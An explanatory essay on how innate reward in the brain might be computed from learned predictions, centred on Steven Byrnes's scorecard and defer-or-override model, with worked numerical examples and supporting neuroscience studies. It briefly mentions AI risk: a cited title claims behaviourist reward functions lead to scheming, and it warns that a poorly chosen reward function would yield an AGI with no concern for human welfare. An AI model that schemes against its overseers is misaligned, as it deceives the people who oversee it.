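# How innate reward in the brain may be computed from learned predictions, and what that implies for brain-like AI

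## Innate reward, learned value and the parts of the brain involved

Animals are born with some likes and dislikes, such as a dislike of pain and a liking for food when hungry. Neuroscientists often describe these with the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns to act from rewards. In this description, the genome gives each brain a reward function, a rule that takes in certain facts and produces a positive or negative signal. This signal, called innate reward, shapes what the animal learns to do. It is less clear which facts the rule takes in.

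A person lying in bed in the dark, warm and fed, can feel pleasure at remembering praise or dread at the thought of tomorrow's exam, even though nothing around them has changed. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives the similar example of realising that a confusing remark an important person made an hour ago was a compliment. Byrnes counts the pleasure as a real reward, produced by thinking alone. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who arrived at a related idea separately, argues that the cortical areas active in memory and fantasy must generate reward themselves, because otherwise they could not compete for our attention.

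A more conservative reading is that the pleasure is only a learned expectation of good things to come, with no innate reward behind it. Reinforcement learning has separate terms for the two.

### Reward, value and the temporal-difference error

The textbook agent moves through a series of states. In each state s, it chooses an action a using a rule called a policy, and receives a reward r(s, a), which is a single number. Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that a person usually writes this reward function by hand. In the standard form, the reward depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks in some environments, no reward function of this form can capture the task.

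The value function V(s) is a learned estimate of how much reward lies ahead of a state. It adds up the expected future rewards and gives later ones less weight, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent improves the estimate step by step. When it passes from state s to the next state s′, it computes the temporal-difference error, also known as the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

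It then moves V(s) a small way in the direction of the error, by αδ, where α is the learning rate.

A dog hears its owner open a tin, then smells the food, then eats. Suppose the sound has a learned value of 4 and the smell a value of 10, with a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α = 0.1. When the dog smells the food, it hasn't eaten yet, so r = 0 and the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. This raises the value of the sound from 4 to 4.5. The dog then eats, for a reward of 10 with no further reward to follow. The error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, because the value of the smell already predicted the full reward. If the owner instead puts the tin away after the dog smells the food, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

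Some neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, behave much like δ. They fire in a burst after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicts a reward, hardly respond to a fully expected reward, and pause when an expected reward doesn't come. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) cites papers from 1996 and 1997 by Read Montague, Peter Dayan, Terrence Sejnowski and Wolfram Schultz among those that made reinforcement learning prominent in neuroscience.

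The dog's error at the smell was positive even though its reward was zero, and the same could happen to the person in bed. If a new thought has a higher learned value than the thought before it, δ is positive, and a burst of dopamine may follow without any innate reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes how learned predictors of primary reward come to act as rewards themselves. Psychologists call these secondary rewards, and a pleasant thought could be one of them.

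Reward and value can have opposite signs. In *Reward function design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug. Taking it would produce strong positive reward, but many people refuse it because they do not want to become addicted. For them, the plan to take the drug has a negative learned value, and that value determines their choice. Some people with an addiction even take a medicine such as naltrexone, which blunts the reward.

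Over time, though, learning moves value towards reward, which gives a way to tell the two readings apart. Suppose a thought has a value of −10 because it resembles something bad, but each time it comes to mind nothing bad follows and the next state is neutral. With α = 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining value, so after 22 visits the value is between −1 and 0. A dread that lasts for years without any bad outcome is therefore hard, but not impossible, to explain by learned value alone. The thought may occasionally precede real harm, or the person may push it away so quickly that little is unlearned.

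### What a reward can be a function of

Byrnes gives the example of a person who either sees a big spider or has good reason to believe that one is nearby but cannot see it. Both situations are dangerous, so a good reward function would mark both as bad. A designer could base the function on the actual state of the world, on sensor readings, or on what the agent's learned model predicts or believes, and this choice affects when the negative reward appears.

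| Basis of the reward | A spider is in the room, unnoticed | The person sees it, then shuts their eyes | A plastic spider is in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world (state-based) | Negative | Negative throughout | None |
| Sensor readings (observation-based) | None | Negative, then stops | Negative |
| The agent's own model (prediction-based) | None | Negative throughout | Negative only if the person takes it for real |

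State-based reward suits a simulator such as a video game, where the programmer can look up the position of every object and assign points based on it. No brain has such direct access to the world outside the body, so a reward that depends on spiders has to be computed from the animal's senses and what it has learned.

The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one hidden nearby. If sight alone triggers the negative reward, believing that a spider is hidden will at first seem bad because it resembles seeing one. That effect then fades, as in the 22 visits above, and the person learns that shutting their eyes solves the problem. Byrnes concludes that the brain must generalise "upstream" of the reward signal, so that the belief itself triggers real negative reward and the fear persists. The argument is slightly weaker than it seems, because hidden spiders do sometimes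 reappear, and an ordinary value function would keep as much fear as those later encounters justify. It also shows only that such a reward would be useful, which is not yet evidence that brains have one.

Most artificial agents get their reward from outcomes or measurements of outcomes. Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he says that almost every reward function in the AI literature is of this type, and names curiosity as an exception. A curiosity reward function rewards an agent for meeting something new, and what counts as new depends on what the agent has already learned.

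The idea that reward comes from inside the animal is older than Byrnes's proposal. Textbook diagrams place the source of reward in the environment, which Singh and colleagues, following earlier work by Barto and Richard Sutton, call seriously misleading for animals. They divide the environment into an external part and an internal part, which consists of bodily and brain systems outside the learner proper. They put the "critic" that issues reward in the internal part, so all reward is internal. On this view, cheese causes reward signals in a hungry mouse's brain when the mouse eats it, rather than being a reward itself. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) makes the same distinction, using "rewards" for events in the environment and "reward signals" for what happens inside the agent.

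However, a reward can be computed inside the animal without depending on anything the animal has learned, as in theories of homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal condition. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a drive as a function of the body's internal state that is lowest at the ideal point, and reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive. Suppose the ideal energy level is 100, the animal is at 60, and drive is the distance between them. A meal that adds 20 cuts the drive from 40 to 20, for a reward of +20. The same meal at a level of 100 raises the drive from 0 to 20, for a reward of −20. The formula explains why food is rewarding only when the animal is hungry, without using any forecasts or beliefs. *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) proposes rewards of this kind for machines.

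Singh and colleagues also asked which reward functions evolution would favour. They put simulated agents in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained fitness only for the time it spent not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and agents learned under each one over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best function gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, although water by itself added nothing to fitness. It far outperformed functions that rewarded only the relief of hunger. Functions that penalised thirst too heavily also did badly, because their agents kept themselves well watered but gained less fitness. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, replaced the search over reward functions with simulated births and deaths. Their agents inherit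 a reward function from a parent, with mutations, and positive rewards for food evolve. In both studies, selection acts on the results of a reward function, whatever its inputs. Neither study shows that selection would favour reward functions that use learned predictions as an input, but neither setup rules this out.

The definition that Singh and colleagues use allows reward to depend on predictions. Their reward function takes the agent's state as input, and what belongs to that state can depend on how the agent is built and how it learns. Mathematically, a prediction-based reward is therefore just a state-based reward with the agent's beliefs counted as part of the state. But beliefs change over a lifetime, so a reward that depends on them can differ between two moments when the room and the body are exactly alike, as it does for the person in bed.

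### Learning areas and innate circuits

The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, monitors the condition of the body and triggers suitable responses. In an undernourished animal, it causes hunger, makes food rewarding and reduces fertility and growth. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs reflexes such as vomiting and does some sensory processing itself. In mice, one brainstem circuit detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the animal run. The upper brainstem also contains most of the brain's dopamine neurons.

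The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns a model of the world and uses it to perceive, remember and plan. The striatum lies beneath the cortex and receives signals from it, along with much of the brain's dopamine. It learns what tends to lead to reward. The amygdala, a small cluster of cells on each side of the brain, learns which sights, sounds and smells predict danger or food, and helps trigger bodily reactions such as a racing heart.

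Byrnes sorts these regions by whether they "learn from scratch". In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he says a region learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He puts the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum in this group, which makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, and calls it the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, because it sends the learning areas the signals that train them. In plainer terms, the two subsystems are the learning areas and the innate circuits.

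Learning areas have innate learning rules and an innate large-scale layout, so the claim is narrower than "the mind is a blank slate". Some innate circuits, including parts of the hypothalamus, also change with experience, though Byrnes holds that they adjust a few specific settings rather than build a model.

Several observations support this division. The cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout but handles vision, language and planning, as we would expect if one kind of learning machinery received different inputs. The human cerebellum has some 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in ways that seem locally random, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection. Any circuit that uses the output of those cells therefore has to learn what it represents. Evidence from newborns is harder to use. Some researchers hold that the cortex controls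 almost none of a newborn's movements, but by the age of three months an infant has had about four million waking seconds to learn.

This is Byrnes's framing, not a consensus. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that the cortex contains specialised modules shaped by evolution, and would probably reject the idea that it learns from scratch. Byrnes finds it hard to say where neuroscientists stand, since few have asked the question in this form. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls his theory "far from validated in its details". It does cite a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the idea that species-specific detail evolved there, although a region might need many cell types for jobs unrelated to training the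 cortex.

Even without the whole division, the puzzle about reward arises if some reward circuits are innate and some of the concepts that motivate people are learned, and few would dispute either. In *Two subsystems*, also revised in January 2026, Byrnes explains why this combination is awkward. The genome can wire a detector in the brainstem to a reaction in the brainstem because both are in predictable places. It cannot do the same for debt, grades or soy sauce, because which neurons represent them depends on a person's experience. For a thought about an exam to produce innate reward, the signal has to reach the innate circuits through a learned link, and those circuits may accept or override the link's forecast.

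Byrnes is interested in these questions because of AI. By brain-like AGI he means a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects using techniques similar to the human brain's. He expects it to use a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented, in which the system predicts the consequences of its plans and a learned value function evaluates them. Such a system would still need a reward function, which *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes as a slot in the source code that programmers can fill with whatever they like, such as a reward for growth in a company's bank balance. Byrnes warns that the wrong choice would produce an AGI with no concern for human welfare, and he considers finding the right one an open technical problem.

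## A circuit in which innate reward depends on learned predictions

Byrnes has proposed a circuit through which a thought about an exam, or anything else a person has learned about, could produce innate reward. He first published it in 2022 and last revised it in June 2026. In this circuit, learned predictors turn each thought into a short list of forecasts, and innate circuits compute the reward from these forecasts and signals about the body.

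### From a thought to a valence signal

At any moment the cortex settles on one thought, such as "I'll go to the gym". Byrnes uses the word "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing, including perceiving, remembering and carrying out an action. The circuit then works as follows:

1. Learned predictors in the striatum and amygdala read the thought. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and each forecasts one innate signal, such as salivation, goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. One predictor forecasts valence, the signal for whether the thought is good or bad all things considered. Byrnes calls the full list of forecasts the scorecard.
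2. The innate circuits combine the scorecard with information of their own, such as pain, hunger and the taste of whatever is in the mouth.
3. They trigger bodily reactions and send the actual valence back to the cortex. If it is positive, the thought persists and can move the muscles. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another, such as "what if I went to the café instead?"
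4. They also send each predictor a correction signal, which carries the value it should have forecast. Byrnes thinks that dopamine neurons deliver most of these signals.

All four steps run continuously and at the same time.

The genome cannot wire a circuit to learned concepts such as debt, but it can wire an innate circuit to the scorecard. Everyone has a goosebumps predictor in roughly the same place, for example, so the genome can connect the circuit to its output. Byrnes told a reader that the scorecard's categories are innate and its scores are learned, so nobody has a debt predictor. He compares a predictor to a teaching assistant who at first gives random grades, and the innate circuit to a professor who corrects them afterwards. The correcting circuit is simple enough for the genome to build because it only has to judge what has already happened, such as whether there was an electric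 shock.

A golfer who often gets hit in the face just after someone shouts "Fore!" will soon flinch at the shout. The flinch predictor receives many signals from the cortex, most of them irrelevant, and strengthens its connections to those that tend to be active shortly before the blow (0.3 seconds in Byrnes's example). The predictor can learn faster than by trial and error because the correction gives it the right answer, rather than only indicating whether its output was good or bad.

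The useful signals may include imagination and knowledge, such as knowing that one is playing golf. Someone who cannot cry at will may be able to cry by picturing kittens shivering in the rain. Byrnes finds this indirect control encouraging for his model, in which valence trains voluntary actions but other signals train tears and salivation. This is weak evidence, because many other arrangements would also prevent direct control of tears.

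### Deferring and override

A forecast of only the next 0.3 seconds would not motivate someone to go upstairs for a sweater. To allow longer forecasts, Byrnes gives the innate circuits two modes, defer and override. When the circuits defer, they pass a forecast through as if it were true, so the predictor receives its own output back as the correction. When they override, they substitute their own signal. Each forecast has its own mode, so the circuits can defer on valence while they override on goosebumps.

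Suppose a person downstairs feels cold and thinks of a sweater in the bedroom, 30 seconds away. While the person climbs the stairs, the innate circuits receive no evidence about how things are going, so they defer to the valence guess, which becomes the actual valence. Once the sweater is on, the circuits detect warmth and softness and override the guess with a positive valence.

If the guess starts at 0, the override is +1 and the learning rate is 0.5, each trip moves the guess half of the remaining way to 1:

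| Trip | Valence on the stairs | Override when the sweater is on | Guess after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +1 | 0.875 |

On the first trip, the circuit does not motivate the person to climb, so they need another reason, such as a friend's advice or a resemblance to other warm things.

These numbers assume that the thought "I'm getting my sweater" lasts for the whole trip. The predictor applies the same connections to that thought at the bottom of the stairs and at the top, so a correction at the top also changes the prediction at the bottom. A textbook learner that treated every 0.3 seconds as a separate state would divide the climb into 100 states. Value would move back one state per trip and reach the bottom stair only after about 100 trips. Byrnes notes that, by the same reasoning, planning a holiday a month ahead would take about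 10 million earlier holidays.

Thoughts sometimes change while the innate circuits are deferring, and the new guess then corrects the old one. If the person remembers halfway up that the sweater is in the wash, the guess falls, and the plan to fetch it loses some of its value. This rule would go wrong if it applied to every change of thought. Someone doing maths homework might be considering taking the square root of both sides when a phone alarm goes off for an appointment. How they feel about the appointment is irrelevant to whether taking the square root is a good idea. In June 2026, Byrnes added a mechanism that briefly sets the learning rate to zero at such interruptions, and he suggests that a pause in the firing of certain neurons in the striatum produces this effect.

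Deferring can also let a false forecast persist. The psychiatrist David Burns has described how he wanted to join a stage crew in high school but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher had him stand on top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for more than ten minutes, and then the fear suddenly disappeared for good.

On Byrnes's account, the view and the thoughts at the top of the ladder stayed much the same, so the fear predictors kept producing the same strong forecast. The innate circuits followed this forecast, so the heart kept racing and the predictors received no error signal. Eventually an innate circuit overrode the forecast because a draining state of alarm had gone on too long with nothing happening. This calmed the body and gave the predictors their first error signal.

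Under the textbook rule, the fear should instead fade gradually. With no reward and an unchanging state, the error is γV − V, which pulls a negative value towards zero from the first moment. The sudden end that Burns remembers fits an override better. But this is one person's recollection, Byrnes came across it as an illustration and not as a test, and he has not identified the circuit that ends the alarm. Researchers could test the model's prediction that, in an unchanging situation, minutes of fear without an override should teach a person almost nothing.

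### The next override or the sum of rewards

In textbook reinforcement learning, value is the discounted sum of all future rewards. In Byrnes's circuit, the guess moves towards the next override alone, or towards its average if that override is uncertain. The two rules agree when only one reward is to come, as in the Go program AlphaGo, which received +1 or −1 at the end of a game and nothing before that.

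The two rules give different values when there are two rewards. Byrnes imagines a jelly bean that tastes good, after which a monster bites off the eater's arm. Suppose the taste is worth +1 and the bite, one step later, is worth −10, with a discount factor of 0.9. Before the bean is eaten, the discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, but the next override is +1, so a learner that blindly followed the second rule would eat the bean.

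Byrnes replies that a person who knows about the monster will think of the bite while considering the bean, which makes the whole plan seem bad. Foresight then comes from what the thought contains, so the value function does not have to add anything up. This works for consequences that come to mind, but the two rules should still lead to different behaviour in habits that people carry out without thinking ahead.

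Byrnes prefers the next-override rule partly because of how people remember pain. If a stubbed toe hurts at −1 per second, the undiscounted sum is −20 for 20 seconds of pain and −40 for 40 seconds, while the next override is −1 in both cases. He does not remember the longer pain as twice as bad. Psychologists have found a similar pattern, called the peak-end rule, in which people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. However, the memory of a pain may differ from the value that guides the next choice.

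Byrnes also accepts that the summing rule could produce the same result if reward depended on value. That rule trains the guess towards r + γV(s′). The innate circuits could set this target to R by sending a reward of r = R − γV(s′), because the value terms cancel. He suspects that the brain does something between the two rules, though closer to the next-override rule, and does not think the rest of his model depends on the exact rule.

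### Overrides that rest on other predictions

An override based on a sweater's warmth resembles ordinary reward, because the warmth is a physical event. In Byrnes's model, an override can also depend on the rest of the scorecard. Suppose a very thirsty person remembers a bottle of water in the fridge. The predictor for drinking gives 0.9, but the valence guess is only 0.1 because the bottle has never mattered much. The innate circuits receive both predictions and a thirst signal, and override the valence to +0.8. After the person drinks three glasses, the same thought produces the same two predictions, but the circuits defer to the valence guess, so the valence is 0.1.

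The thought doesn't put any water on the tongue in either case. The +0.8 comes from an innate rule, but one of the inputs to that rule is learned. The +0.8 also trains the valence guess, just as the warmth of the sweater did. Byrnes uses this mechanism to explain why salt-deprived rats suddenly seek out salt, and why someone alone in bed can enjoy laughing at a funny thought.

People often object, sometimes with moral outrage, to his claim that innate drives lie behind the pleasures of friendship and discovery. He thinks they picture innate drives as responding only to outside events such as food or injury. If the innate circuits also take forecasts as inputs, a thought about a friend can affect them too. The scorecard also limits what theorists can propose. To posit an innate reward for justice, they have to show how the genome could build it from a limited set of forecasts and bodily signals.

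Byrnes does not believe that the brain switches completely from one mode to the other. He expects a weighted average:

actual valence = w × innate signal + (1 − w) × valence guess

Byrnes identifies the innate signal in this formula with pleasure or displeasure. If the stairs are cold and slightly unpleasant, the innate signal might be −0.2. With a guess of 0.75 and a w of 0.2, the valence is 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.56, so the person keeps climbing without enjoying it. When Byrnes published this account of pleasure, he gave about a 30 percent chance that he would think it was importantly wrong within a year or two.

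### Is this reward, or only value?

While the innate circuits defer to the learned guess, valence equals that guess. Byrnes agreed with a reader that in this mode all the information that steers thought comes from the learning areas. In textbook terms, the brain is then doing temporal-difference learning with a reward of zero, so the pleasant expectation on the stairs is value, not reward. Only cases where the innate circuits override the guess can support the claim that thoughts produce reward.

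Even the overrides fit the textbook definition if, as before, the agent's beliefs count as part of the state. Let x be the condition of the room and the body, h the current thought, and w the strengths of the predictors' connections. The scorecard p depends on h and w, and the innate circuits compute

R = f(p(h, w), x)

where the genome fixes f. If we define a larger state z = (x, h, w), then R is a fixed function of z. No experiment could refute the claim that reward depends on the state if the state may include the whole brain.

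The distinction still matters in practice. Because w is learned, two people with identical innate circuits can get different rewards from the same exam results. And because h is part of the state, a person can get reward by thinking, whereas a video game agent that earns points for coins cannot.

Experiments can also detect a difference between a stored value and an override. A stored value changes only through learning, but an override can change as soon as the body's state does, as with the thirsty person. If an animal's response to a cue switches from aversion to attraction before any new experience of the outcome, a stored value cannot be the whole explanation. But an animal that imagines the outcome and evaluates it afresh could show the same switch, so this result alone would not establish Byrnes's circuit.

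Persistence is a less useful test. A reward based on a thought can also fade, because the visceral prediction behind it is learned too and has its own corrections.

### Why daydreaming does not replace eating

If the thought of food can be rewarding, we need to explain why a hungry animal looks for food instead of just imagining it. Byrnes's main answer is that the innate circuits correct the predictors. His standard example is a predictor that triggers the production of digestive enzymes before a meal. If it keeps triggering production and no food arrives, the innate circuits override it and stop production. The predictor then learns to distinguish "I'm about to eat lunch" from "I'm imagining lunch", because food soon follows only the first.

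He explains the limits of wishful thinking in a similar way. A hungry person could try to believe that food has magically appeared in the cupboard, but the thought would include the knowledge that they are fooling themselves, and self-deception has usually led to disappointment before.

A reader objected that hungry people salivate whenever they imagine food, and that this does not seem to wear off. Byrnes expected that it would wear off if, for weeks, people repeatedly imagined food and then went hours without a meal, but he was not sure.

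In the same discussion he suggested another answer, in which the innate circuits reward changes in the forecast of food instead of its level. If a daydream raises the forecast from 0 to 0.6, the reward is +0.6. When the daydream ends and the forecast returns to 0, the reward is −0.6, so the total is zero. The person could keep the 0.6 by never ending the daydream, but would receive it only once, and holding the image in mind takes continuous effort.

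*Thought for Food* (2010) reports five experiments on imagined eating. People who imagined eating a food such as cheese many times later ate less of it than people who imagined eating it fewer times, imagined eating a different food, or imagined no eating. They wanted the food less but did not find it less tasty. Daydreaming therefore does replace a little eating, at least when repeated enough. The result fits a model in which corrections lower the valence guess without changing the innate response to taste. It fits ordinary habituation, the paper's interpretation, equally well. The experiments did not measure whether the imagining was itself rewarding.

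### Liking as an early draft of value

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a reward made of such changes potential-based shaping. It is meant to speed up learning without altering what the agent finally learns to value. Dayan (2022) uses it in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* to explain why food tastes good at all.

An animal needs nutrients, but the gut takes a long time to measure them, and by then it is hard to tell which action provided them. Taste gives an immediate estimate. Dayan proposes that "liking", the pleasure of a taste, is a provisional estimate of the food's long-run worth, which later information can cancel. "Wanting", how strongly a food motivates behaviour, eventually follows its nutritional value. He cites experiments in which an animal licks one substance while a tube delivers another directly to its stomach. The substance that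 reaches the stomach strongly influences how much the animal goes on to consume.

Dayan writes the draft value of a state as φ(s) and adds its change to the temporal-difference error, here without discounting:

δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

In his simulation, food appears on 30 percent of trials and yields a reward of 1 when the body digests it, about ten steps later. With ordinary learning, the value takes many trials to spread back to the starting state. If taste instead sets φ to 1 from the first bite until digestion, that bite produces an error of 1 before the animal has learned anything. At digestion, the reward of 1 arrives as φ falls back to 0, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0. The starting state reaches its correct value of 0.3 much sooner.

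A very sweet food with no nutrients might have φ = 2 and r = 0. Learning then lowers V to −2, which exactly cancels the draft. A bland but nutritious food with φ = 0 and r = 2 ends up with V = 2. A draft that fades too early temporarily lowers the starting value. When Dayan let φ decline steadily after the bite and spread the reward over several steps, the starting value rose quickly, dipped between about trials 200 and 400, and then recovered.

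Both Dayan and Byrnes describe a fast evaluative signal that arrives before the true outcome. In Dayan's model of eating, the signal depends on the senses, mainly taste and smell, and has no effect on final values. In Byrnes's model, it can depend on thoughts, and the valence guess learns to match it. The difference would matter a lot for a pleasure such as being admired. If that pleasure worked like the signal in Dayan's model, admiration that never led to anything else would eventually stop attracting people, whereas in Byrnes's model it could attract them for life.

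### Can the loop stay stable?

Engineers are wary of systems that feed their output back into their input, as happens when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker. Byrnes says he has only run through the algorithm in his head and has not simulated it.

The simplest case is reassuring. Take a thought A followed by a thought B, which always ends in an override of 1. Each trial moves the guess for B towards 1 and the guess for A towards the current guess for B. With a learning rate α, the remaining errors change like this:

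- new error of B = (1 − α) × error of B
- new error of A = (1 − α) × error of A + α × error of B

For any α between 0 and 1, both errors shrink to zero. With α = 0.5, the guess for B goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, while the guess for A goes 0, 0.25, 0.5. The proof relies on A and B being stored separately and on overrides that do not depend on the guesses. Real neurons share connections between many thoughts, so the proof does not apply to them.

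One reader pointed out a problem with the time delay. A predictor that compares its output with its own output 0.3 seconds later will have no error if the output is constant or if it oscillates with a period of 0.3 seconds. Byrnes replied that a predictor with fixed connections gives the same output as long as the thought stays the same, so an oscillation would require the connections to change within a fraction of a second. He expects them to change over several seconds.

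The reader answered that a slow predictor would learn too little from rare overrides. If an innate circuit overrides for one second a week, the predictor gets outside information less than two millionths of the time. Byrnes thinks overrides usually last longer, and that the brain can replay important events later. He guesses that Burns stayed on the ladder for at least five or ten seconds after he became calm. If Burns had left the ladder within the first fraction of a second, Byrnes would be much less confident that the cure would last. Slow learning also does not imply slow reactions, since a flinch can be very fast once the predictor has learned it.

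Another difficulty is that a forecast can affect the override it is supposed to predict. If the enzyme predictor calls for too much, it causes the very override that stops production. Byrnes gives an example on a scale from 0 to 10, where each override is either 0 or 10:

| Predictor's output | Share of overrides that are 0 | Average override | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 90% | 1.0 | Down |
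| 1.8 | 85% | 1.5 | Down |
| 1.7 | 83% | 1.7 | None |

At 1.7 the output equals the average override, so learning stops. Another reader doubted that this counts as predicting the next override. Hours before dinner, the next override will most likely be a signal for more enzymes, but a useful predictor should keep its output low until dinner is near. Byrnes came to agree that "prediction" is a slightly misleading word for one part of a control system. He also noted that if an override always copied the current output, the predictor would be stable at whatever random value it started with. Stability alone therefore doesn't make the forecasts useful, and the innate circuits have to supply real information often enough.

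### Models with several dopamine signals

Byrnes's circuit needs many separate correction signals, whereas in the 1990s theory dopamine neurons broadcast a single reward prediction error. Byrnes's earlier essay *Big picture of phasic dopamine* describes one of the findings that do not fit the older theory. When an animal learns that a light predicts juice, the dopamine response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice shrinks. Under simple temporal-difference learning, the two would change at the same rate.

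In 2007, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues proposed an alternative called PVLV, for "primary value, learned value". It has one system for rewards such as juice and another for the cues that predict them, so the two responses can change at different speeds. As *Timing and expectation of reward* describes the model, the lateral hypothalamus signals to dopamine neurons that a reward has arrived. The central amygdala learns to make the dopamine neurons fire at the cue, and neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, learn to cancel the response to an expected reward. The version in *A systems-neuroscience model of phasic dopamine* (2020) accounts for many results that had seemed inconsistent with a simple prediction error.

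PVLV's amygdala component updates its forecast when actual rewards arrive or fail to arrive, much as Byrnes's predictors learn from overrides. That forecast goes directly to the dopamine neurons, whereas Byrnes adds an innate step in between, which weighs the forecast against the body's needs and can reverse its effect. *Timing and expectation of reward* objects that PVLV's cancelling signal hardly depends on time, and that the model's designers do not explain how the signal would adjust to different delays.

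Byrnes considers a 2024 model by Lee and colleagues the closest match to his views in the literature, though an imperfect one. In their model, each dopamine neuron calculates a reward prediction error from only some features of the situation, depending on which inputs it gets from the cortex and striatum. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports dopamine neurons that respond to particular visual features, as this model would predict, but notes that the responses could instead come from the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem. Either way, all the errors in the model of Lee and colleagues concern reward. The model supports the idea of varied signals for valence, but it does not show that other dopamine neurons train predictors of goosebumps or cortisol.

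Dopamine fibres spread widely in the striatum, but *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* (2023), a modelling study, shows that even a broad and unspecific projection can in principle carry many separate error signals at once. It does not show whether the striatum uses them.

Byrnes's model is also hard to refute with recordings alone because it involves so many signals. He once cited as a strength that it could fit almost any correlation between a dopamine neuron and behaviour, and a reader replied that a theory which fits everything predicts very little. Tracing the wiring would be a stricter test. If Byrnes is right, a small group of cells in the amygdala that predicts goosebumps should send its output to the innate circuit for goosebumps and receive its correction signal, directly or indirectly, from that same circuit.

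## The wiring from cortex, striatum and amygdala to the innate circuits

Byrnes expects the brain to contain dozens to hundreds of small cell groups like the one for goosebumps, each with its own two-way connection to an innate circuit. He places them in parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum (near the brain's midline), and the outer part, or shell, of the nucleus accumbens. He assigns most of the rest of the striatum to the valence guess. Finding only a single broad pathway that turned hypothalamic activity up or down would be evidence against his hypothesis, because such a pathway could not carry separate predictions of salivation, nausea and goosebumps.

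In 2000, the neuroanatomist Larry Swanson proposed that the cerebral hemispheres control behaviour through the same wiring plan, repeated throughout. The cortex, the striatum and the pallidum (a group of nuclei that receives much of the striatum's output) all send fibres down to a column of cell groups in the hypothalamus and upper brainstem. The front of this column helps control eating, drinking, defence and reproduction, and the back helps control exploring and foraging.

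Negishi, Navarro and colleagues (2025) tested part of this plan in *Elaborating the connections of a closed-loop forebrain circuit in the rat* by injecting two tracers, one that travels forwards along nerve fibres and one that travels backwards. Their draft report covers four male rats, with another 27 animals still to analyse. They found a column of accumbens cells that sends fibres to the lateral hypothalamus both directly and through part of the pallidum. Areas of the medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and hippocampus also reach the hypothalamus directly. The hypothalamus connects to a nucleus in the thalamus, which sends fibres back to the same cortical areas and accumbens column. These connections form a closed loop, as Byrnes's model requires, but the loop returns through the thalamus rather than through dopamine neurons.

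### What the descending routes do

Tracing shows where fibres go. Researchers often use optogenetics to find out what those fibres do. They give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then switch the neurons on or off with light.

In *Accumbal D1R Neurons Projecting to Lateral Hypothalamus Authorize Feeding*, O'Connor, Kremer and colleagues (2015) studied the route from the accumbens shell to the lateral hypothalamus in mice. They injected a tracer into the hypothalamus, and about 94 percent of the 1,246 shell cells that took it up had the D1 type of dopamine receptor. The shell cells release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and many of their targets are hypothalamic neurons that also release GABA. In brain slices, 28 of 36 GABA-releasing neurons in the hypothalamus responded to input from the accumbens.

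Most of the D1 cells fired less when a mouse began licking liquid fat and more when it stopped. Silencing them made well-fed mice drink more, and made a sudden sound and light less likely to interrupt their drinking. Stimulating the cells' endings in the hypothalamus for half a second could make a mouse stop before its next lick. Longer stimulation reduced drinking even in mice that had gone 24 hours without food.

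Some of these D1 cells promote eating rather than restrain it. In *A subset of dopamine receptor-expressing neurons in the nucleus accumbens controls feeding*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided the D1 cells into four subtypes by the genes they use. When fasted male mice ate again, about 70 percent of the cells in one subtype became active, compared with about 20 percent in the others. Cells of this subtype also inhibit neurons in the lateral hypothalamus, including ones that respond to leptin, a hormone from body fat that suppresses appetite. Stimulating this subtype made mice eat more, and silencing it made them eat less.

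Two groups of cells with the same transmitter, receptor type and destination can therefore have opposite effects, which is good evidence for separate channels. The effects were specific to food, since manipulating the subtype did not change movement, anxiety or interest in other mice. It also did not affect place preference, a common test of whether something is rewarding, so this channel may drive eating without producing reward.

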